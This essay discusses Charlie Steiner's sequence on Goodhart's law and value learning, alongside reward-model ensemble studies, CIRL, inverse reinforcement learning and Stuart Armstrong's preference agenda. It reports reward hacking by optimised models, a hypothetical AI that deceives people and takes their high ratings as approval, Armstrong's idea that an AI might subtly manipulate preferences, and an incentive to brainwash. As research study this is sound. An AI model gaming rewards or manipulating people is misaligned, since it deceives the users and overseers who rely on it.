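Someone has to decide which models are reasonable. If both the rational and the anti-rational models of Mira are included, they disagree about everything she cares about, so the domain of validity is empty. Steiner's requirement that models be agent-shaped is meant to exclude the anti-rational one, but "agent-shaped" still lacks a definition. The models also lack a common scale. A rating of 1,000 from the tenth model may mean that it predicts bliss, or only that its units are smaller. Steiner lists comparing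 preferences across models as an open problem.

Models can also share an error, even if there is no V for them to be wrong about. Suppose all ten models rate a meal 9 and you find it disgusting. Your disgust supports an eleventh model that the AI didn't have. Relative Goodhart can describe this failure as a disagreement with the eleventh model, but the AI could not have found it by comparing the other ten.

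### Experiments with several reward models

One reader of *Models Modeling Models* suggested training an ensemble of models from different random starting points and treating situations where they agree as safe. Researchers have tried something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats the learned reward as a surrogate for an underlying utility, which is the Absolute picture.

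Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, both to supply the preferences and to score the results. They ran the main comparisons on clean data and on data with 25% of the preferences flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. With noisy data, however, averaging the five models' scores eventually led to worse answers as the number of answers to choose from grew, while taking the lowest score or penalizing variance among the scores did not.

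In their reinforcement learning runs with noisy data, disagreement among the five reward models, measured by variance, grew about 2.5 times when the language model optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the mean minus a variance penalty. The cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which considerably reduced performance.

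Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made their reward models more varied by pretraining five language models from scratch with different seeds and turning each into five reward models. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best, and further training of the language model made them agree less. This comes close to measuring a domain of validity, because the models agreed on data like their training data but disagreed on summaries optimised against them.

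Using more varied models helped. Summaries chosen by the mean rating of five separately pretrained models beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, against 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The choice of rule mattered less, and the mean usually did as well as any other. The problem of scale also arose in practice, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences in their ratings. One model could rate every answer to that prompt a hundred points higher than another model and still agree with it on each comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues had to push the ratings towards zero during training to make a minimum or a median meaningful.

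All the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to some harmful changes, because they extrapolated in the same wrong direction far from their training data. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The amount of reward hacking (high scores without real improvement) detected also depended on the judge. A language model that had never seen the preference data detected more of it than a larger reward model trained on that data.

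More recent work hasn't removed this limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for selection by disagreement and cites a similar one from 2022, in which asking people to label the examples an ensemble was least sure about worked no better than choosing examples at random. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, had more success by combining disagreement among models with disagreement among the people who supply the preferences. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, though the tests were in simple decision tasks and simulated control. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that one form of caution, keeping a model close to its original behaviour while it learned from fixed data, made reward hacking worse when the model later learned from its own outputs.

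These experiments support Steiner on one point. Researchers write of "true" reward, but they measure how another model or judge scores the answers that one model scores highest. They provide much less evidence about whether his proposal would work, because the models in each ensemble vary far less than the ones he has in mind. They learn from the same comparisons and all predict which answer a rater would prefer. None of them represents the rater as someone with beliefs who can be fooled. Steiner's models would differ in how they represent a person, so they might catch errors that five reward models share. The gain from separate pretraining suggests that more variety helps, but those ensembles are still far less varied than his ten thousand models would be.

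This bears on the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on how hard it optimises. Growing disagreement between models could be a warning that this point is near, but there was no such warning before the lists and the long summaries appeared.

### Conflicting preferences and unfamiliar futures

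One reader thought Steiner could say nearly everything in the fourth post more simply. People have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, for example, diverting a runaway tram kills one person but saves several, so a dislike of killing conflicts with a wish to save lives. The reader called this a "subagent" view, which treats a person as a group of smaller agents.

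Steiner accepted the rephrasing but not the picture of subagents. Some people do bargain with themselves, such as by promising themselves a reward for doing chores. But one can also describe a thermostat with several models, and those models don't bargain with each other. He also wouldn't settle the trolley problem by pushing the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. The reader answered that he had only meant a parallel between working out how an AI should model people and working out how the brain produces motivation. Steiner still didn't think the parallel was very deep.

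The reader's wording is simpler for the trolley problem and loses nothing, but it works less well for the addict. Saying that he has two conflicting preferences assumes that he wants heroin, and the two models of him disagree about whether he does.

The same reader raised a more practical difficulty in a comment on the last post. Sometimes every option is unfamiliar, so an AI can't stay inside the domain of validity. This happens because the future differs from the past, and it is more likely if we want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner had said only that he wouldn't trust his own judgment in situations selected to make it go wrong, and that he would want a trustworthy AI to recognize such situations and avoid them. The reader agreed about those situations but considered them a special case.

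Steiner's definition allows a better answer because the domain depends on agreement about preferences, so something physically new can still lie inside it. A vaccine may contain a new molecule, but every reasonable model of a person includes a preference not to get the disease. Agreement also comes in degrees, so an AI can prefer the options on which the models disagree least, even if they disagree somewhat about all of them. Neither point helps much with destructive uploading, where the models disagree about whether the person survives.

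### Four tests for practical proposals

In the last post, Steiner looks for AI designs that respond to the full breadth of human values, let people express meta-preferences, are cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar states, and avoid obvious harm. He doesn't require these designs to contain a large collection of models, and compares this to how engineers use control rods in a nuclear reactor even though the theory of chain reactions is about the concentration of uranium.

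The most direct approach is labor-intensive human supervision. The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before handing out any fish, and people can likewise check an AI's plans so thoroughly that faking a good result is harder for the AI than producing one. This prevents obvious harm as long as the supervisors understand what the AI is doing, and fails dramatically when they don't. People can give feedback on almost anything, so supervision is broad in principle, though less so if they only approve or reject the AI's own proposals. Caution depends on the supervisors noticing that something strange is going on. Steiner is least sure about meta-preferences, because the AI might learn to produce plans that pass inspection without learning to reason about people as they would want. Tools that explain an AI's inner workings would help, but they have to learn how people want things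 explained, which is much the same problem.

Limits on side effects, or on how much power an AI may gain, do well on caution but do little to address harm in familiar situations. They also get in the way if we want the AI to make large changes. One might combine them with other methods, using each to meet one of the tests, but Steiner points out that meta-preferences can't be handled separately in this way, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works. A setting for "how much side effect" is easy to understand and adjust, but adjusting it doesn't change how a side effect is defined.

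Quantilizers limit the search. A quantilizer starts from plans of the kind people ordinarily make, ranks them by a proxy and picks at random from the best, say, 1%. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was before. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that the proxy happens to rate highest. An AI that searches all the plans for the highest-rated one will always choose it, while a quantilizer will choose it once in 10,000 times. The protection weakens with repetition, because choosing two steps this way can make a disastrous pair up to 10,000 times as likely. Steiner's larger complaint is that a random plan from the top 1% of ordinary ones isn't good enough for problems that people find hard. Quantilizers meet the requirement for caution, but they are only as broad as the proxy and have no way to take meta-preferences into account.

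Steiner gives his highest rating to an AI that imitates human reasoning, but faster and for longer. It would cover a broad range of values, use something like human judgment about extremes and respond to at least some important meta-preferences. It would also avoid obvious harm better than people do, which he calls "not a ringing endorsement". He denies that this approach relies on a hidden human utility function, because he thinks there isn't one, and he adds that deciding what counts as better reasoning again takes meta-preferences. His main worry is that a system that reasons just as people do may be too weak to compete with other AI, and that the more its builders strengthen it, the less reason there is to expect its behaviour to reflect the values of the human reasoning it started from.

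## Inverse reinforcement learning, Stuart Armstrong's programme and the reception

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a separate theory of how people choose, unlike an AI that imitates human reasoning. Steiner approves of giving an AI an explicit model of people and objects only to the model researchers usually supply. Stuart Armstrong shares that objection and has tried to build a better one.

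### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary IRL, the AI learns by watching someone act. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative version, CIRL, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world for the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. The assistant updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions and chooses actions to maximise the expected reward.

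This gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose Lena wants a salad, and her kitchen robot considers soup and salad equally likely. The right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. She can start by chopping tomatoes, which is worth 1 but would be just as useful for soup, or by washing lettuce, which is worth 0.8 and only makes sense for a salad. If she chops tomatoes, the robot has to guess, and the expected total is 6. If she washes lettuce, the robot can tell she wants a salad, and the total is 10.8.

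To draw this conclusion, the robot needs a model of how Lena chooses. Steiner discusses the version that uses the usual Boltzmann rationality, which allows only for random mistakes. He objects that people don't think of their preferences, or equivalently their mistakes, this way. For example, a man who stays up until one every night doesn't see this as a series of random mistakes.

Steiner also thinks that CIRL can find perverse solutions, because it infers utilities and then maximises their expected value. Suppose an AI sees a man buy ten carrots every week. It thinks there is a 99% chance that he likes to eat carrots and a 1% chance that he likes orange objects, the more the better. Ten carrots are worth 10 on either theory. Five thousand traffic cones are worth nothing on the first and 5,000 on the second, so their expected value is 50, and the AI buys the cones instead. Steiner thinks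 this risk helps to explain why the CIRL paper took its examples from very small gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares.

Steiner accepts that the man's reaction to the cones could correct the AI. Similarly, a robot on its way to fetch coffee may be about to run over a baby, see people rush for the stop button, and conclude that it is doing something wrong. But a robot with a bad enough model of people may get exactly the reactions it expected and take them as confirmation. In *New year, new research agenda post* (early 2022), Steiner gives the example of an AI that assumes people can't be manipulated. If it deceives them and they rate the result highly, it concludes that they love being deceived. To recognise this as manipulation, the AI would have to disregard some of the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, and it needs their meta-preferences to know which ones.

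The same post points to a more basic problem than these. CIRL can handle irrational people if someone specifies how they are irrational and which events count as their actions. Nobody can do this for real people, so the AI ends up inferring the values of whatever process fits the part of its model meant for a person. In a forum comment, Steiner suggested that an AI using its own most predictive concepts might conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2".

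Steiner still prefers explicit models to plain imitation. A language model that has learned to reproduce what people write about values doesn't distinguish what they value from what they say. It might reject the steps that lead to a cure for cancer because people wouldn't recognise them as good. Steiner considers his plan close to the work of Stuart Russell's group, which developed CIRL, except that he wants the AI to start out uncertain about how to model people as well as about what they want.

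### What happens when the model of choice is wrong

When Rohin Shah began working on human biases in IRL, all the existing techniques assumed that people were optimal, an assumption he called "clearly false" on the podcast AXRP (2020). The harm a false assumption does depends on the kind of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a mild kind, in which the learner is wrong only about β, the parameter for how random the person's behaviour is. In the standard formula, β and the rewards appear only as a product, so doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. A learner with the wrong β therefore gets all the rewards wrong by the same factor and still ranks the options correctly. The upper limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as high for an error of 50% as for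 one of 10%.

Systematic mistakes are worse because they can reverse the ranking, as they do for the man who stays up late. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which the inferred rewards were highly sensitive to errors in the assumed model of behaviour. Researchers have improved the results by also learning how people fall short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this earlier work assumes people's behaviour stays fixed, and their own method is for people who are still learning. For example, a beginner at chess may keep losing her queen without wanting to, and next month she will play differently.

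IRL is still useful for narrow tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes its success in predicting the paths of vehicles and guiding self-driving cars in unfamiliar places. It also mentions that the rewards can be determined exactly if the researcher knows how reward relates to choice and already knows a way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation. An engineer may be able to specify such a way of acting for a driving task. Doing so for a whole life would require deciding which way of living has exactly zero value, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

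This research supports Steiner's complaint that a wrong model of people leads to wrong values. It doesn't test his further claim that there is no single right model, because it assumes that people have definite rewards to recover.

### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda in June 2019 for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of IRL in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. Armstrong starts from the view that human preferences are changeable, easy to manipulate, contradictory and underdefined (they give no answer in many situations). He says the utility function is to be constructed, because no one has a method for discovering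 a true one.

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which exist in a person's own mental model and compare two situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". The impossibility result he proved with Mindermann doesn't rule them out, because they are features of what goes on in the brain and not of behaviour. Armstrong admits that calling these features preferences is a normative assumption. The AI would also have to work out what the symbols in a person's head refer to, and he proposes doing this by testing which internal variables predict which facts about the world.

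People have few such models in mind at any moment, so the AI would also consider how they would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create the preference it is meant to reveal. The AI would then group similar preferences, extend each group to cover all possible worlds, put them on a common scale and add them up according to their strength. Meta-preferences change the weights. Suppose the heroin addict's wish for heroin has a weight of 6 and his wish for a life without it has a weight of 4, so the sum favours heroin. If his wish not to be ruled by the craving halves the first weight to 3, the sum favours a life without heroin, and the AI would help him find a clinic.

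In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and remarked that there might be a cleaner way to combine them. He knew many of the choices in the procedure were arbitrary, but hoped that any reasonable version would avoid disaster, partly because a strong preference such as "don't kill everyone" would survive in every version. That is plausible for extreme outcomes, but the arbitrary choices matter for the addict, because a rule that cut the first weight by a quarter instead of a half would leave heroin ahead.

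One reader of the agenda couldn't see how to extend his wish for positive conscious experiences to all possible worlds, because he had no way to tell which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, and assigned the problem to the step that works out what people's symbols refer to.

Armstrong also acknowledged that if an AI tells people "this is what you really prefer", they will almost certainly say no. He suggested involving them in the construction and, if the result was known to be fairly safe, perhaps having the AI subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. A reader replied that people who found this out would trust the AI less. On Steiner's account, the objection is more fundamental, because most people have a strong meta-preference against being manipulated, and an AI that ignored it would already have failed.

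### When concepts come apart

Armstrong's later work is about what he calls model splintering, in which the concepts that define a goal stop fitting the world. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he describes an AI that tries to make people happy and learns from whether they click "I'm happy with that interaction" afterwards. In its training data, people who click also smile. Later, some people smile and leave without clicking, and some bored people click at random. The AI now has two candidate goals, clicks and smiles, that fit its training data equally well. Armstrong proposes that it measure how much the best plans for the two goals differ and treat a large difference as a warning.

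The AI can then ask people which candidate they meant, or choose cautiously between them. Asking stops working once the AI is capable enough to predict how people will answer each version of a question, because choosing the question then amounts to choosing its own goal. At that point, Armstrong writes, we have nothing left to teach it, and it has to rely on what it has learned about our judgment, with some extra caution.

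Armstrong calls the positive task concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its old definition no longer works. He gives a historical example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview. The people who wrote "all men are created equal" didn't have votes for women in mind, but the phrase leads fairly directly to them. He also says there is no "true essence of human value" to aim for. He concludes that theory guarantees neither success nor failure, so people need to experiment.

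Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, started with images. In one dataset, smiling faces always appeared with the word "happy" and unsmiling ones with the word "sad", and the task was to notice that a classifier could be relying on either the face or the word. Even a picture of two identical digits contained hundreds of features that a classifier could use, including every curve of every digit. Which features are worth separating depends on which ones stop occurring together in new, unlabelled pictures. Armstrong concluded that getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it. The same is true of Steiner's collection of models.

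The interviewer, Daniel Filan, challenged Armstrong on cautious choice with an example. Filan wants his bank balance to be high. This preference could be extrapolated to mean that he will always want a high balance, or that he will want a low one once Bitcoin's ledger reaches a certain length. After that point the two extrapolations are exact opposites, so no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong replied that cautious combination was only a placeholder. He would reject the second extrapolation because it is more complicated, because nothing else that people value behaves like that, and because people would say that they don't want their values to flip. The last reason is a meta-preference, and Steiner also relies on meta-preferences.

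### Where Steiner and Armstrong differ

A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* asked Steiner how the sequence compared with Armstrong's work. Steiner conceded that several of its central ideas were more Armstrong's than his: that human preferences are underdefined, that part of what we call Goodhart's law comes from this, and that it is all right to pick something that seems good to us. He thought the biggest contrast was that he hadn't, as far as he remembered, used the word "utility" in the whole sequence. (The rewritten last post does use it, to deny that there is a human utility function.)

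The reader replied that Armstrong wants a utility function because agents that maximise one are in reflective equilibrium, meaning that they don't want to change their goals when they think about them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a reason to revise these preferences, since they would keep paying to swap one drink for the next. An agent with a utility function would expect to do worse by its own standard if it changed that function. Armstrong gives the same reason in his agenda, and adds that if human preferences are going to become fixed soon, it is better to choose a stable version than to let them drift until they settle. He acknowledges that such a function leaves little room for moral change. Steiner has less reason to accept this limit, because he wants people's meta-preferences to keep revising how the AI models those people, but he doesn't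 explain what would keep his AI stable.

Armstrong and Steiner also locate preferences in different places. For Armstrong, partial preferences are inside people's heads, in the models they use to think about their own lives. Steiner objected in a comment on the 2019 agenda that the resulting preferences belong to the AI's model of the person, and that once someone has chosen that model and a learning procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check them against. He worried about having to explain this to the public. Armstrong suggested a gentler wording, that people have no *consistent* preferences and the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. But that wording brings back the idea that there is something to approximate, which Steiner was trying to get rid of.

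Steiner set out his view on when to start building in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He liked the agenda better than most proposals but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition succeeded when researchers gave up such parts in favour of large models and computing power, and he expected value learning to go the same way. He compared Armstrong to someone drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He was especially doubtful about letting meta-preferences guide the process, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

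A commenter thought Steiner was making the problem look harder than it is, because an AI could find every reasonable way to extend its training data, construct cases where these extensions disagree, and ask people about those cases until it is confident enough. Steiner answered that people's own judgment fails in unfamiliar cases. He also distinguished several things that "generalising well" can mean. For example, an AI that learns to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary may keep improving at those numbers and still be unable to write 33.

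*New year, new research agenda post* sketches what Steiner would build with unlimited computing power. The AI generates a huge variety of models of the world, each with some claim about what a person values. It scores them using a set of rules and some labelled examples, and combines the best ones cautiously to rate plans. It then looks for preferences about the modelling itself, adjusts the rules a little to respect them, and starts again. About ten pieces are missing, including how to choose the first rules, and Steiner calls them "miracles". Armstrong's plan has gaps too, but it has led to a worked toy model and to experiments. Steiner's approach also needs time. He gave even odds that superintelligent AI would arrive between 2031 and 2049, and said that if it were coming very soon, he would rather try to keep humans in control and hope for the best.

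When people's concepts stop fitting a new situation, Armstrong mostly wants the AI to extend the concepts to it, while Steiner mostly wants the AI to avoid the situation. They differ only in degree, since Armstrong would also count ambiguous, extreme situations slightly against a plan. But Armstrong has the better answer to the reader who pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar. Women's suffrage was once unfamiliar, and an AI that avoided every situation that strained people's concepts would have advised against it.

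### How readers received the sequence

The sequence attracted modest attention. On 30 January 2026, Steiner's five posts had 22, 14, 12, 12 and 11 points on the Alignment Forum, with 18 comments in all. Scores are higher on LessWrong, where the introduction had 48 points in November 2025 and *Models Modeling Models* had 23. For comparison, *Humans interpreting humans* lists Armstrong's agenda at 70. Scores reflect how many forum members read and liked a post, and are weak evidence of whether its argument is sound.

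Roger Dearnaley later gave the sequence its warmest endorsement, calling it excellent. He thought it reached about the same conclusions as his own post, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*. He wants an AI to study human values as a soft science and not to trust any model of them outside the range where experiments support it. His practical advice is close to Steiner's, but he describes the method as Bayesian, while Steiner insists that an AI needn't treat different accounts of a person as rival guesses about one true account.

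Most mentions of the sequence in later forum debates came from Steiner himself, who usually raised it to argue that an AI should model people as they want to be modelled. Under a post about aligning reinforcement-learning agents, a reader liked this idea and asked whether the sequence formalised it. Steiner replied "Nope, sorry!" and explained that he could write down a formula, but that it would contain terms such as "how agent-shaped a model is", which hide the hard problems. No academic paper appears to cite the sequence, and nobody appears to have tried to implement it. The experiments with several reward models came from other lines of work.

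### The search for exact concepts

John Wentworth defends almost the opposite approach to Goodhart's law in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He argues that some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical definition so exact that it holds up however hard someone optimises against it. His example is a device that must not leak secrets by radio. Requiring zero correlation between the secret and the signal isn't enough. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device broadcasts its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone listening learns whether the secret is 0. The mutual information, which measures how much the signal reveals about the secret, is about 0.92 bits here. If engineers make it zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the signal.

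Wentworth hopes to find such definitions for goals, for optimisation and perhaps for human values, or at least for a "pointer" from which an AI could work the values out. Steiner replied in the comments that the pointer would be messy too. He considers some of his intuitions to be real values and others mere biases, and the way he separates them is messy. He granted that any satisfactory value learner can be described as if it assigned people some True Values, but thought that looking for them leads researchers to try to eliminate real ambiguity.

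Wentworth answered that things often look messy only because nobody has understood them yet. He had once wrongly thought biology was inherently messy. He argued that the value of a nail is complicated too, but competitive markets and reputations reliably produce good nails, and economists can describe these mechanisms exactly. Steiner objected that the mechanisms stop working if the factory owner is too clever or technology changes too much. Wentworth did not see this as a problem, because the theory of markets also specifies when markets fail.

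He is right that a messy appearance is weak evidence. But in his best example, mathematics makes exact an idea of a leak that everyone already shares, and people don't share an idea of what the addict wants. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued similarly in the same discussion that "Steve's preferences right now" are easy to point to but contradict each other, so somebody still has to decide what an AI should do about them. If the AI aims for whatever Steve will approve of afterwards, it has a reason to brainwash him.

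*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also denies that a utility function can represent everything a person values, but it moves further away from preferences than Steiner does. It proposes aligning an AI with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected agree on them. An assistant for the addict would then follow agreed standards for helping people with addictions, without first having to settle which model of him is right. Steiner would still want it to consider how the addict wants to be understood.
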